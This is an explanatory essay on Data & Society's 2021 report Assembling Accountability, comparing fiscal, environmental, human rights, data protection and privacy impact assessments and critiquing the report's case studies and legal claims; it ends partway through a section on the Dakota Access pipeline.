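# Assembling Accountability (2021): Data & Society's Comparison of Impact Assessments and Its Lessons for Algorithms

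## The report, its question and the five kinds of assessment it compares

An algorithmic impact assessment is a study of a computer system that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which families a child welfare office investigates. The assessor describes the system, estimates its effects on those people, and identifies who is accountable for those effects. The idea comes from older fields. American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of large projects since 1970, and similar assessments exist for city budgets, privacy and human rights.

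Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a June 2021 report, compares five of these older kinds of assessment to find out what an algorithmic one would need before it could hold anyone to account. Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute that studies data-centric and automated technology. Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf wrote the report. All five had worked at the institute, though Elish had moved to Google by the time of publication. The Luminate Foundation funded the work through its support of the institute's AI on the Ground Initiative. The US National Science Foundation contributed through a research project called PERVADE, and a Princeton policy centre supported Watkins's share. On 29 June, Moss and colleagues offered the report to regulators, advocates, public-interest technologists, technology companies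 and critical scholars as a practical tool for judging current and proposed assessment rules.

The same five people had written two conference papers earlier that year. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) set out the theory in March at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) followed in May with six observations on how such assessments can go wrong. The second paper draws on the same five fields as the report and contains a short version of the report's main list. It refers readers to the report for the fuller argument.

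### One name for several procedures

In 2021 "algorithmic impact assessment" had no settled meaning. Watkins and colleagues called it an "umbrella term" for a range of processes and documents. Canadian federal agencies, for example, filled in a questionnaire. A bill in the US Congress would have required large companies to study their own systems, but it did not settle what the study should include. Facebook and Google were commissioning human rights assessments of their platforms and products. These procedures differed in who assessed the system, who read the result and what happened if the system did poorly.

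Lawmakers still had a good reason to like the idea. As Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, the essay that accompanied the report, a legislature can't become expert in everything it wants to regulate, and an assessment rule means it doesn't have to. Members of Congress did not need to understand airborne coal ash or lead in soil to pass the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). They required expert study before a project could go ahead, and the standards for that study changed as the science changed and as members of the public challenged the findings.

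A law of this sort doesn't specify the assessment methods, so somebody else has to. Moss and colleagues regard some self-assessment by technology companies as inevitable, but they are more worried that the companies will also choose the metrics. They therefore ask which design choices determine whether an assessment protects the people a system affects.

### What an impact assessment is: Menlo Park, 2016

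*Assembling Accountability* defines impact assessment as a process for simultaneously documenting an undertaking, evaluating the impacts it might cause and assigning responsibility for them. It uses "impact" to mean a measurable stand-in for a harm, not the harm itself. Assessors typically measure impacts against alternative scenarios, including one in which nothing is built.

The simplest case in *Assembling Accountability* is a fiscal impact assessment, which forecasts what new building will cost a local government and what it will bring in. According to the report, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide in 2016 whether to permit a mixed-use development near the centre of town, proposed by a developer the report calls "Sobato Corp." City planners hired a private firm, BAE Urban Economics, to work out whether the new taxes would cover the extra police and fire protection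 and whether the schools could afford more children.

The document the report cites, BAE Urban Economics' *ConnectMenlo Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2016), instead covers an update to the citywide general plan and a rezoning of the M-2 area, a district on San Francisco Bay at the city's northern edge. The plan provided for about 4 million square feet of non-residential space, 400 hotel rooms and 5,500 homes by 2040. The Sobrato Organization, a developer, did have a project in that district, but it consisted of two office buildings, according to CEQAnet's *Commonwealth Corporate Center Project*, an entry in California's register of environmental reviews. That project had its own financial analysis, which the planning commission looked at in 2014, according to The Almanac's *Menlo Park new office complex to bring traffic plus revenue* (2014). The report's vignette appears to merge the two cases.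 BAE's analysis is still a good example of how such an assessment works.

BAE counted each resident as one person to serve and each employee as a third of a person, because residents use local services more heavily and spend more of the day in the city. That gave Menlo Park a "service population" of 43,790 in 2015, to which the full plan would add 17,450. Where BAE could identify the extra staff and equipment a department would need, it used those costs. For other departments, it divided the budget by the service population and multiplied the result by the expected growth. It also estimated much of the revenue per person. For example, BAE estimated that a resident makes $11,683 of taxable purchases a year in the city, which receives 0.95 percent of that amount, so 14,150 new residents would bring in about $1.6 million a year.

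The firm then did these calculations for the plan, two smaller versions of it and a "No Project" alternative. In the "No Project" alternative, developers build everything that the existing plan already allowed, so it differs from the city as it stood in 2015. The yearly net effects at full build-out, in millions of 2015 dollars, were as follows.

| Budget | Existing plan, fully built | Added by the rezoning | Total |
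|---|---|---|---|
| City general fund | +2.6 | +5.7 | +8.3 |
| Fire protection district | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Sequoia Union High School District | +0.2 | −6.2 | −6.0 |
| Las Lomitas Elementary School District | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Menlo Park City Elementary School District | −3.4 | 0 | −3.4 |

The plan was worth $8.3 million a year to the city compared with the buildings then standing and the projects already on the way, but only $5.7 million compared with a future without the project. Both figures rest on a guess about future tenants. Sales tax on trade between businesses could yield from $0.6 million to $6.0 million a year, depending on which firms moved in, and BAE used a middle estimate of $2.7 million.

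Assembling Accountability emphasizes that the procedure makes unlike things comparable. The quality of children's schooling, the safety of the streets and the kinds of jobs on offer all become amounts of money in the city's budget, which the council can then weigh in what passes for a rational decision. BAE's tables, for example, count a school's income and spending but not how well the children learn. But BAE kept the city's account separate from those of the fire and school districts rather than reducing everything to one figure. The city gains $8.3 million a year, while three school districts together lose about $10 million. Adding up all five rows leaves a surplus of roughly $0.7 million.

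A lot therefore depends on whose budget people look at. A few days before the council was due to review the plan in November 2016, The Almanac's *Tuesday* (2016) reported the $8.3 million and the city's gains under the two smaller versions, $5.2 million and $6.8 million, but no figures for the schools.

*Assembling Accountability* says that if the council decided badly, residents could seek redress only at the next election. This is true of the fiscal assessment, which informs a decision but gives nobody a right to contest it. In late December, however, the neighbouring city of East Palo Alto gave notice that it would sue over the plan under California's environmental review law, citing displacement of residents, traffic and housing, as The Almanac reported. The two cities settled in 2017, and the settlement obliged Menlo Park to analyse the effects of a later building project on housing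 and transport, according to the city's web page on that project, *1350 Adams Court*. East Palo Alto was able to obtain this settlement because it could invoke a law on environmental assessment, which is a different kind of assessment from the fiscal one.

### The other four kinds

An environmental impact assessment helps a public agency decide whether to grant a permit for a project such as a gas field or pipeline. In the United States, the governing law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which applies when a project receives federal funds or crosses state lines. The developer usually hires a consulting firm to do the study, and the agency can ask for changes, delay the permit or refuse it.

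When *Assembling Accountability* was published in 2021, no jurisdiction required companies to carry out human rights impact assessments or to follow their recommendations. A company orders one to learn how its supply chain, policies or products affect people's rights, sometimes after a public outcry. The standard is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Outside consultants normally do the work, but the company decides which findings to act on and whether to publish them.

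The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that puts people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation uses the assessment to decide on safeguards and to show that it complies with the regulation. Large companies generally do the assessment themselves, while smaller ones may hire a consultant. A national data protection authority can demand to see the document and impose fines.

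Privacy impact assessments are the American counterpart for government. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to carry one out when they launch or change a system that handles personally identifiable information. The agency's own staff, often a privacy or information officer, document how the system collects, shares and protects the data, check those practices against the rules, and publish the result. Some private companies also carry out these assessments.

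### Accountability to whom

An agency can stop a pipeline because of an environmental assessment, but a company can ignore a human rights assessment it dislikes. *Assembling Accountability* describes that difference using a definition from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public accountability. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. When an energy company applies to drill on federal land, the company is the actor, the Bureau of Land Management is the forum, and the consequence may be a refused permit.

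From this definition, *Assembling Accountability* concludes that voluntary auditing and voluntary transparency do not amount to accountability. When a company tests its own system against standards it chose, the people who explain the system and the people who judge the explanation belong to the same circle of designers, vendors and operators, so there is no forum. The report acknowledges that such work has important effects, and predicts that technical audits will make up the bulk of any future assessment.

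The inference holds if the forum must stand outside the organisation, as *Assembling Accountability* reads Bovens. Bovens's wording doesn't rule out an internal judge such as an ombudsman, and the report concedes that one is possible in theory, but it argues that robust accountability needs somebody external. It also wants the outsider to have real power, from law or from strong social, political and economic norms, and it treats an external forum that can't force changes as a failure. Elsewhere, though, it uses "forum" more loosely, counting voters and even a public that can only censure or boycott as forums of a kind. A company that publishes a damning audit of itself also faces that sort of public, but it doesn't face anyone who can compel it to answer, and the report's case is strongest on that point.

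The Menlo Park case shows how easily the roles of actor and forum shift. In the vignette, the developer is the actor and the council is the forum. In the report's comparison table, the municipal authorities are the actor and their constituents are the forum. The table fits the real events better, because the city proposed the plan, hired the assessor and made the decision.

### How the authors worked, and the limits of the method

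Assembling Accountability bases its comparison on historical and scholarly texts about each field, sample assessments, and legislation and regulations. From these it draws ten components that every assessment process has to settle, such as who does the assessing and what triggers it. It describes no interviews or fieldwork, and it does not measure whether assessments in any of the five fields had reduced harm. Watkins and colleagues saw little evidence on whether algorithmic impact assessment would be effective, or even desirable.

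Assembling Accountability compares these five kinds of assessment because the harms they address resemble common algorithmic harms and because institutions that would take part in algorithmic assessments already use them. That is a sensible way to look for lessons, but it makes generalising from the results difficult. The report leaves out health, social, biodiversity and racial equity assessments, yet its summary presents the ten components as common to all existing types. The evidence is also mostly American. The report covers fiscal, environmental and privacy assessment through US practice, and data protection is the only field whose governing law comes from elsewhere.

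*Assembling Accountability* deliberately recommends no particular design for impact assessments. It argues that assessment regimes grow out of legislation, lawsuits and argument among the people involved, and that what an assessor should measure becomes clear only as it becomes clear who must answer to whom. It also argues that a single process is unlikely to suit every system and sector. Instead, it says that whoever designs an assessment should keep the measured impacts as close as possible to the harms people suffer, involve a wide range of people in arranging the process, and guard against the ways each component is known to fail.

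## How harms become measurable impacts

Data & Society's report uses a hiring algorithm to show how an impact differs from a harm. If the algorithm makes mistakes about women and men at different rates, the impact is the difference in error rates, and the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job.

A company can reduce the measured impact without reducing the harm. In an invented example, the software wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified women and 10 percent of qualified men. The company could close the gap by wrongly rejecting 20 percent of qualified men too. The measured impact would vanish, but the software would treat women no better than before. On this point, Metcalf and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it.

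An algorithmic system can do harm when it fails and also when it works as its designers intended, a problem Data & Society calls the "specification dilemma." Error rates don't measure the second kind of harm. If facial recognition software makes a wrong match, police may arrest an innocent person, or a tenant may be unable to enter their building. But even correct matches can deter people from joining a protest or help a stalker identify a stranger. Better accuracy would prevent some wrongful arrests, but it would also make the software more useful to stalkers. A regulator therefore can't use an accuracy test alone to decide whether anyone should be using the software.

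### Why impacts and accountability take shape together

The FAccT paper's central claim is that people decide what counts as an impact at the same time as they decide who must answer for it, and that each decision shapes the other. Metcalf and colleagues call this co-construction, a term from science and technology studies, which examines how scientific work and social conditions affect each other.

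*Assembling Accountability* bases its argument on the fact that nobody can observe an impact directly, because an impact is the difference between the world with a project and the world without it. Assessors therefore have to choose a baseline and decide which differences to count, and those choices depend on who has to answer to whom. American environmental law makes developers answer to permitting agencies for the state of water, air and soil, so assessors estimate pollutant levels with and without the project. Accountability also depends on measurement, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an effect that nobody has agreed how to measure. The effects themselves, such as pollutants in the water, are real whether or not anyone measures them.

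A pollutant level doesn't measure the harms to people living near the water, such as illness, inedible crops or the loss of a river they used to enjoy. Connecting the level to these harms takes several kinds of expert. A chemist can explain how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist how exposed children learn. These experts can cooperate because an impact is what sociologists call a boundary object, something that different groups understand in their own ways but can still work on together. A wildlife biologist and a soil scientist mean different things by "environmental impact", yet both can contribute to the same assessment.

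This kind of cooperation requires standard measures, which leave out context. The same pollutant level matters more to a family that eats fish from the river than to one that doesn't. Metcalf and colleagues add that the people who suffer most tend to have the least power over what assessors count, a pattern researchers have documented in studies of environmental racism.

Assembling Accountability expects algorithmic assessments to have a similar bias towards whatever is already easy to measure. In the United States, researchers have developed many ways to measure unequal treatment of groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Companies have a reason to use these measures to limit their liability under that law. Nobody has equally good tools for measuring discrimination against other groups or harms that do not involve discrimination.

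### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where it had about 20 million users. About 650,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had fled to Bangladesh, and the UN's human rights chief strongly suspected genocide. Metcalf and colleagues say that the assessment never mentioned the refugee crisis and used the word "genocide" twice. Data & Society's report says that it did not use the word "refugee" or directly acknowledge the genocide.

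BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) largely bears them out. The word "refugee" appears in neither the findings nor the recommendations, and the Rohingya come up only in passing. "Genocide" appears twice, first where BSR praises Facebook for banning military officials, and then where it recommends that Facebook support access to remedy for "victims of genocide and crimes against humanity". BSR takes for granted in the second passage that there were such victims, so it is a little too strong to say that BSR didn't acknowledge them. The FAccT paper is too generous in saying that BSR saw a role for Facebook in providing remedies. BSR wanted Facebook to publicise remedies that others might offer, and expressly did not recommend that Facebook provide any itself.

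The omissions follow partly from how BSR defined the job. It said that it was not conducting a fact-finding mission on human rights violations, and it focused on future risks. For each risk, it considered how many people the harm could affect, how serious it would be and whether a remedy could restore the victim's position. It then estimated the likelihood over five years, Facebook's connection to the harm and Facebook's power to prevent it. One risk was that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that spread hate speech or incite violence. Metcalf and colleagues quote this as an "actual impact", but BSR listed it as a possible event. BSR did say that such risks had already materialised and were still doing so, and that lives were in danger, but it did not describe what had happened to anyone.

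BSR's judgement of Facebook's connection to the violence is a clearer example of co-construction than the missing word "refugee", because it settled both what counted against Facebook and what Facebook had a duty to help remedy. BSR followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should help to remedy a harm that it causes or contributes to. If its products are only linked to the harm, the company has no such duty, although it may choose to help. BSR decided that Facebook was only linked to hate speech and incitement, because users wrote the posts, but that it contributed to a violation when it removed legitimate posts by mistake. BSR knew that an algorithm ranked the posts in each user's News Feed, but its findings on security do not consider whether that ranking helped incitement to spread.

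Metcalf and colleagues attribute Facebook's removal of accounts belonging to Myanmar's military chief and others to BSR's assessment and public pressure. This is doubtful because Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations in August 2018, while BSR was still working on the assessment, and BSR's report refers to the ban as a past event.

When the assessment came out that November, Warofka (2018) acknowledged for the company, in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, that it had not done enough before that year. Facebook (2018) announced that it was preserving data for investigators and had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter. BSR had relayed a similar statistic, that Facebook itself had found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in the second quarter, up from 13 percent in late 2017. Both figures cover only content that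 Facebook caught, so they don't show how much it missed or what that content led people to do.

*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) criticized the assessment for avoiding the hard questions raised by a UN fact-finding mission, which had begun to examine social media's role in mass atrocities. In 2020 Facebook set up its Oversight Board to rule on difficult moderation decisions. But Metcalf and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the company had faced no firm consequences, because no outside body had the power to impose any.

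### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In 2015 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requested proposals for software to help the staff who screen reports of child abuse decide which ones need an in-person investigation. The resulting tool drew on public records about the family, including mental health, criminal justice and school records, sometimes covering several generations.

Metcalf and colleagues write that the tool made two predictions. It estimated the chance that somebody would refer the child again if the screener took no further action, and the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care if the screener sent the case for investigation. The investigators did not see the score, so it could not sway their findings.

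Later, however, the same passage describes the first prediction as the chance that the county would screen the child in again. A new referral depends on whether someone reports the family, while screening in depends on the county's response, and neither establishes that anybody hurt the child.

Virginia Eubanks, who examined the tool in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), argued that it predicted official responses to families rather than abuse, so it could miss children whose abuse never came to official attention. It could also make existing unfairness worse. If a county has investigated poor and Black families more readily than others, software trained on its records will learn to predict the same disparity.

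Metcalf and colleagues extend this criticism from the tool to any future assessment of it. Theirs is a prediction, since no law required an algorithmic impact assessment in Allegheny and nobody had done one, but it is plausible. An assessor might test whether the software predicts foster placements equally well for Black and white children. Even a perfect score would show only that the software predicts official decisions, including the unfair ones.

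The case is weaker as evidence that the tool made things worse. Metcalf and colleagues mention technical, ethical and social-scientific reviews but give only Eubanks's findings, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed about the facts or were answering different questions. A technical reviewer could show that the scores predict placements well without contradicting Eubanks. The FAccT paper also doesn't compare the tool with how screeners decided before they had it, although its own account of impact calls for that comparison. A biased tool could still reduce harm if screeners made less fair decisions without it. *A relationship and not a thing*, a later preprint by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), still cited the tool as an example of unsettled debate over methods.

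### The assessor's regress

Readers of an assessment need a way to tell whether it has missed the harm that matters most. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the obvious way is circular, a problem they call the assessor's regress. An organisation carries out an assessment to find out what harm a system might do. To judge whether the assessment was adequate, it checks whether the assessment detected the possible harms. But it needs to know what those harms are to check this, and finding that out requires an assessment.

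The idea is adapted from the sociology of science. Harry Collins had described an "experimenter's regress", in which scientists trust a result because a good instrument produced it and trust the instrument because it produces good results. In his best-known example, a dispute from the 1970s, physicists couldn't agree on which gravitational-wave detectors worked because they disagreed about whether there were detectable waves. Donald MacKenzie identified a similar problem in the testing of technology, where people have no independent way to judge whether a tester is competent unless they agree on what a correct result looks like.

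If an organisation is responsible only for the impacts it can foresee through its assessment, a narrow assessment reduces its responsibility.

*Assembling Accountability* argues that only a legitimate forum can settle whether an assessment has covered enough harms and given them the right weight, and that this requires a consensus across different kinds of expertise. In its view, no one group can do this alone. Regulators lack technical expertise and close contact with affected communities, while companies would be judging their own work. Outside critics can neither see a system's design nor order changes to it. Affected people know a great deal about the harms, and Metcalf and colleagues want organisations to acknowledge and pay for that knowledge.

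### Whether consensus closes the circle

The FAccT paper does not address a problem with the premise. The circle is complete only if an assessment is the sole way to find harms, and Metcalf and colleagues' own examples show that there are other ways. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed, without any assessment by the companies, that commercial facial analysis systems were least accurate on darker-skinned women. German journalists, whose work is described in the 2022 preprint, found that adding a bookcase to the background of a job interview video changed the scores that hiring software gave. Critics could see what BSR had left out because the UN and the press had already reported on the flight of the Rohingya.

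The comparison with Collins's physicists is inexact because they could observe gravitational waves only through their detectors, whereas a man the police wrongly arrest knows that something has gone wrong. The regress is more troubling before a system goes into use, when there are no victims to ask. It also remains a problem for harms that nobody can see in a single case, since a rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that software was involved.

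One weakness of consensus is that it can be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues note that risk assessments helped set limits on lead exposure that later proved harmful to children. They accept that no assessment can foresee every harm, and they want people to keep monitoring the gap between impacts and harms. On that reading, a consensus is a provisional decision to stop looking for harms, not proof that all of them have been found.

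The organiser of an assessment also has to choose who takes part. To invite the people at risk, they must already know who those people are, which is part of what the assessment is supposed to find out. BSR consulted about 60 affected people and other stakeholders. It reported two visits to Myanmar, and on one of them it joined meetings that Facebook ran. It reported no visits to the camps in Bangladesh.

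A forum can also conflict with a consensus, because it can rule against a company whose refusal to agree would block the consensus. Metcalf and colleagues say that a regulator cannot dictate what an assessment must include, yet they also want a forum that can order changes. These positions are compatible if experts and communities help develop the standards and the forum decides when they can't agree. The FAccT paper doesn't say what should happen when they can't agree.

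Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald (2022), in *CounterFAccTual*, raise a more practical objection to research on algorithmic fairness in general, especially work that relies on better design and documentation. They argue that such work assumes institutions can enforce people's rights, when many are weak, unprepared for disputes about machine learning or captured by the interests they should hold to account. If they are right, agreeing on a better list of harms will achieve little until the institutions that serve as the forum can enforce those rights.

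### Courts as a forum for the public

The later papers put more weight on the public's power to contest decisions. Cooper and Moss (2022) combined Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum with work in moral philosophy on responsibility and blame. Metcalf and colleagues added the public as a third party in the 2022 preprint. They argue that a regulator that answers to nobody will drift towards the views of the companies it oversees, so the public must be able to challenge it in court.

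*Assembling Accountability* uses environmental law as its model. Opponents of a project can sue, arguing that the assessment ignored an effect or measured it badly, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful design. Judges often look at whether the agency followed the proper procedure and don't settle the science themselves. A successful plaintiff can therefore get an omitted harm considered even if the developer and the agency would rather leave it out.

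This is much harder with algorithms. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) describes the courts as both the main route to redress for algorithmic harms and the main obstacle to it. To have standing to sue in an American federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A small increase in risk across a large population rarely qualifies. Plaintiffs also need expert evidence, and one test judges apply is whether the expert's methods are generally accepted in the field. Consensus is again a problem, because experts still disagree about how to measure what algorithms do.

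The preprint's cases suggest that access to documents would help some plaintiffs. Black video creators sued YouTube, alleging that it had restricted their videos because of their race. The court dismissed the discrimination claim for lack of evidence that YouTube had acted intentionally. Records of how the moderation system worked might have helped with that claim, but they would not have saved the free speech claim, which failed because YouTube is not part of the government. Ride-hailing drivers who relied on the EU's data protection law won access to data on their earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

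*Taking Algorithms to Courts* proposes that impact assessment laws give the public standing in court and the rights to see a developer's documents and contest the regulator's judgement. In the United States, this remedy faces one of the obstacles the group had already described. According to the preprint by Metcalf and colleagues, Supreme Court decisions in 2013 and 2016 established that a "bare procedural violation" is not enough for standing. Congress could give people the right to an adequate assessment, but someone who sued over a bad one might still have to prove a concrete injury.

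## The ten components of an assessment and how each can fail

Setting up an assessment process involves many choices, such as whether the public can sue over a poor assessment. Data & Society groups these choices into ten components and lists the "failure modes" of each, meaning the arrangements that stop an assessment from protecting people. The table gives the question behind each component, two kinds of assessment with very different answers, and the main failure modes.

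| Component | Question | Sharpest contrast | Main failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | What gives the process authority? | Environmental: an act of Congress. Fiscal: respect for rational decisions | Vague law; conflicting purposes; no staff or money; no shared norms |
| Actors and forum | Who answers to whom? | Environmental: developer to permitting agency. Human rights: company to itself | Actor/forum collapse; powerless forum; legal endogeneity |
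| Catalyzing event | What triggers it? | Data protection: high risk to people's rights. Human rights: the company's own choice | Broad exemptions; a trigger that comes too late |
| Time frame | Before or after? | Fiscal: before, with little review later. Human rights: after | Too early; too late; only once |
| Public access | Who can read it? | Environmental: everyone. Human rights: whoever the company chooses | Secrecy; unreadable documents |
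| Public consultation | Who can contribute? | Environmental: anyone, in a required comment period. Fiscal: optional interviews | Unpaid work; empty ritual; barriers for vulnerable people |
| Method | How do assessors get their evidence? | Environmental: fieldwork in many sciences. Privacy: a catalogue of data practices | Too few disciplines; checklists; measures far from harms |
| Assessors | Who does the study? | Environmental: hired consultants. Privacy: the agency's staff | Inexperience; no access to designs; missed harms; conflicts of interest |
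| Impacts | What do they measure? | Fiscal: the city's budget. Privacy: consequences for the agency | Harms that fit no common measure; no agreed remedy; guesswork about the alternative |
| Harms and redress | What can injured people do? | Environmental: go to court. Human rights: rely on the company's goodwill | Unassessed harms; no way to report them |

A failure in one component often causes failures in others. A comment period, for example, does little if the evidence is secret or the agency has already decided. These connections are easiest to see in the report's environmental case, where the process has some form of all ten components.

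### Anadarko's gas wells in Wyoming

In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of wells to extract methane from coal seams across 1,840 acres of northeastern Wyoming. It had leased the land from the federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM) but still needed a permit to build. Federal environmental law gave the assessment its legitimacy, so Anadarko couldn't treat it as optional. The company was the actor and BLM was the forum.

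A company that orders a human rights assessment also decides what to do about the findings. Data & Society calls this actor/forum collapse.

A related failure is legal endogeneity, a term that Metcalf and colleagues take from Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh. Laws need some ambiguity, and managers want discretion, so companies define compliance for themselves. For instance, a company might tick a box to confirm that it has assessed its system without describing the system or its effects. This can happen even with an outside regulator, if the regulator lets companies decide what a good assessment is.

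Anadarko's permit application was the catalyzing event. Data & Society gives two triggers, federal funding and a project that crosses state lines, but neither explains why a private project within Wyoming needed an assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes the trigger as a "major federal action", which can include granting a permit. Even under this broader definition, some actions go unassessed because agencies can exempt whole categories of them.

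The application came before Anadarko had built anything, so BLM could still use the findings. Privacy assessments can take place at any point before a system's launch, and critics worry that designers will have made the important decisions before the assessment begins. But if an assessment starts very early, there may be no definite design to assess.

BLM published the assessment and invited anyone to comment on it. Consultation depends on public access, because people can't usefully criticise evidence they haven't seen. Even a published document may be too technical for most readers, so somebody has to explain it. The people most at risk may not know that the project affects them, or may not have time to comment, so Data & Society suggests paying participants in some cases.

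### Who did the work, and what they measured

Anadarko hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants as the assessor. The firm's fieldworkers recorded the condition of the air, soil and water, and looked for threatened species and historic and prehistoric remains. The consultants then used decades of research on gas development to estimate how Anadarko's engineering plans would affect the area. They graded each impact by severity and recommended ways to reduce it. They also compared the plans with a smaller project and with no construction, allowing for natural erosion and other human activity.

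This method relied on Anadarko's cooperation. Assessors who can't see a design have to use estimates and proxies. Anadarko was also paying for the study, which gave the consultants a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Data & Society considers this conflict of interest less dangerous when an independent forum checks the work, and also suggests pooled or alternative funding for assessors.

When assessors compare building a project with not building it, the developer can describe the project and its benefits in detail, but nobody knows exactly what would happen without it. According to Data & Society, this makes it harder to argue for stopping a project, even when assessors expect it to do harm.

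BLM issued the permit after weighing the environmental effects against energy production and economic activity. If the wells caused harm the assessment had missed, the people affected could in principle go to court. But Assembling Accountability doesn't describe what Big Horn found, what conditions BLM imposed or what happened after drilling began. The case therefore shows how the ten components fit together, but not whether the assessment protected anyone.

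### Two contrasts from data protection and privacy

In April 2020 Germany's public health authority announced plans for Corona-Warn, a phone app that would use Bluetooth to tell people when they had been near someone with COVID-19. The authority judged the risk to people's rights high enough to require a data protection impact assessment. The assessors considered how businesses, hackers or intelligence agencies might misuse the data. The national regulator could impose fines, inspect the developer and seize documents.

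The public's formal role was weaker. Data & Society lists consultation as mandatory in data protection assessments, but the rule it quotes requires organisations to seek people's views only "where appropriate". Even so, an interest group published its own assessment of the app, scientists and scholars signed a critical open letter, and the authority changed how the app would manage data. Data & Society mentions this only in a footnote, although it is the example's best evidence that criticism changed the design. The critics succeeded without a formal comment period, but they had to know about the plans while the authority could still change them.

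In the privacy example, a federal agency that issues travel documents decided in 2013 to build a system that would compare applicants' photographs with images in counterterrorism databases. The agency's chief information coordinator did the privacy assessment and concluded that everything complied with the existing rules. The agency put the assessment online.

Publication gave outsiders a chance to object, but no single outside body had the authority to order changes. The method also left out an obvious harm. The report's account doesn't cover how often the system might mistake an innocent traveller for a suspect, though it does list the possible consequences for the agency, such as fines, lost public trust and a cancelled project. An agency could reduce those risks by following the rules on data handling while still flagging the wrong people. The example is hard to check because Data & Society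 doesn't name the agency or cite the assessment.

### What American environmental law requires

Environmental assessment is Data & Society's strongest example of an external forum, but the report gets several parts of the law wrong. Both the report and the earlier paper by Metcalf and colleagues call the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) the "National Environmental Protection Act." The report also says the process draws authority from the Environmental Protection Agency's power to enforce regulations, but Congress gave oversight of NEPA to the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. Opponents normally use the Administrative Procedure Act to sue the federal agency that approved the project.

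A more important error concerns mitigation, meaning steps to avoid, reduce or compensate for damage. Data & Society says environmental assessment emphasises mitigation, including requirements to set aside money to restore the land. Metcalf and colleagues say NEPA empowers agencies to demand changes from private developers. The leading case on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State.

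The Forest Service had approved a permit for a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time. It estimated that development around the resort might reduce the local mule deer herd by 15 percent, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50 percent. The Forest Service's study described ways to limit the damage, but many depended on local governments, which had not committed to them. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to develop the necessary measures before granting the permit.

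The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. NEPA requires an agency to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but not to adopt a mitigation plan. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, as long as it had studied the effects properly. In the Court's words, NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Other laws can forbid the damage itself, as the Endangered Species Act sometimes does.

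In the Anadarko case, BLM could refuse the permit because laws other than NEPA gave it control over drilling on federal land. NEPA required BLM to study the consequences before it used that power. A legislature that copied only the assessment requirement would require a study but give no one the power to stop the project.

### The shorter assessment and the agency's double role

Data & Society says that Big Horn prepared an environmental impact statement for Anadarko, but the document it cites is an environmental assessment. An assessment is usually a shorter study to find out whether the effects are significant enough to require a full statement. If they aren't, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact". According to the Congressional Research Service, full statements generally run 150 to 300 pages under current law and include a detailed analysis of impacts and alternatives.

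The shorter document may draw on a longer one. In 2008, the same Bureau of Land Management field office produced the *Environmental Assessment (EA) for Anadarko/Lance Oil & Gas Rose Draw Unit Beta* for another gas project, and it incorporated an earlier analysis of oil and gas development across the Powder River Basin. The 2014 assessment may have done the same, in which case its quality depended partly on a study that predated Anadarko's application.

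The division between actor and forum is also less clear than Data & Society suggests. NEPA makes a federal official responsible for the impact statement, even if a developer pays a consultant to draft it. BLM, not Big Horn, is the named author of the 2014 assessment. An agency in this position helps produce the evidence, judges whether it is good enough, and decides on the permit. Anadarko had to answer to BLM, but a court was the outside forum for BLM's own work.

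A later Wyoming project shows how the threat of court action can help. BLM's Casper office had found that EOG Resources' plan for 160 wells at Sand Creek would have no significant impact, and two environmental groups challenged the finding. According to Wyoming Public Media's *Climate Analysis Postpones Sand Creek Project* (2019), the office agreed to redo its analysis of greenhouse gas emissions and pointed to recent court decisions on federal oil and gas projects. Those decisions had set a standard that the groups could use to challenge the Sand Creek project.

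### Did the Dakota Access pipeline stop?

Data & Society offers the Dakota Access oil pipeline as an example of successful redress. It says the project "was halted" after courts found the environmental assessment inadequate. Yet its footnote cites an article whose headline says the pipeline's operator was ignoring the court.

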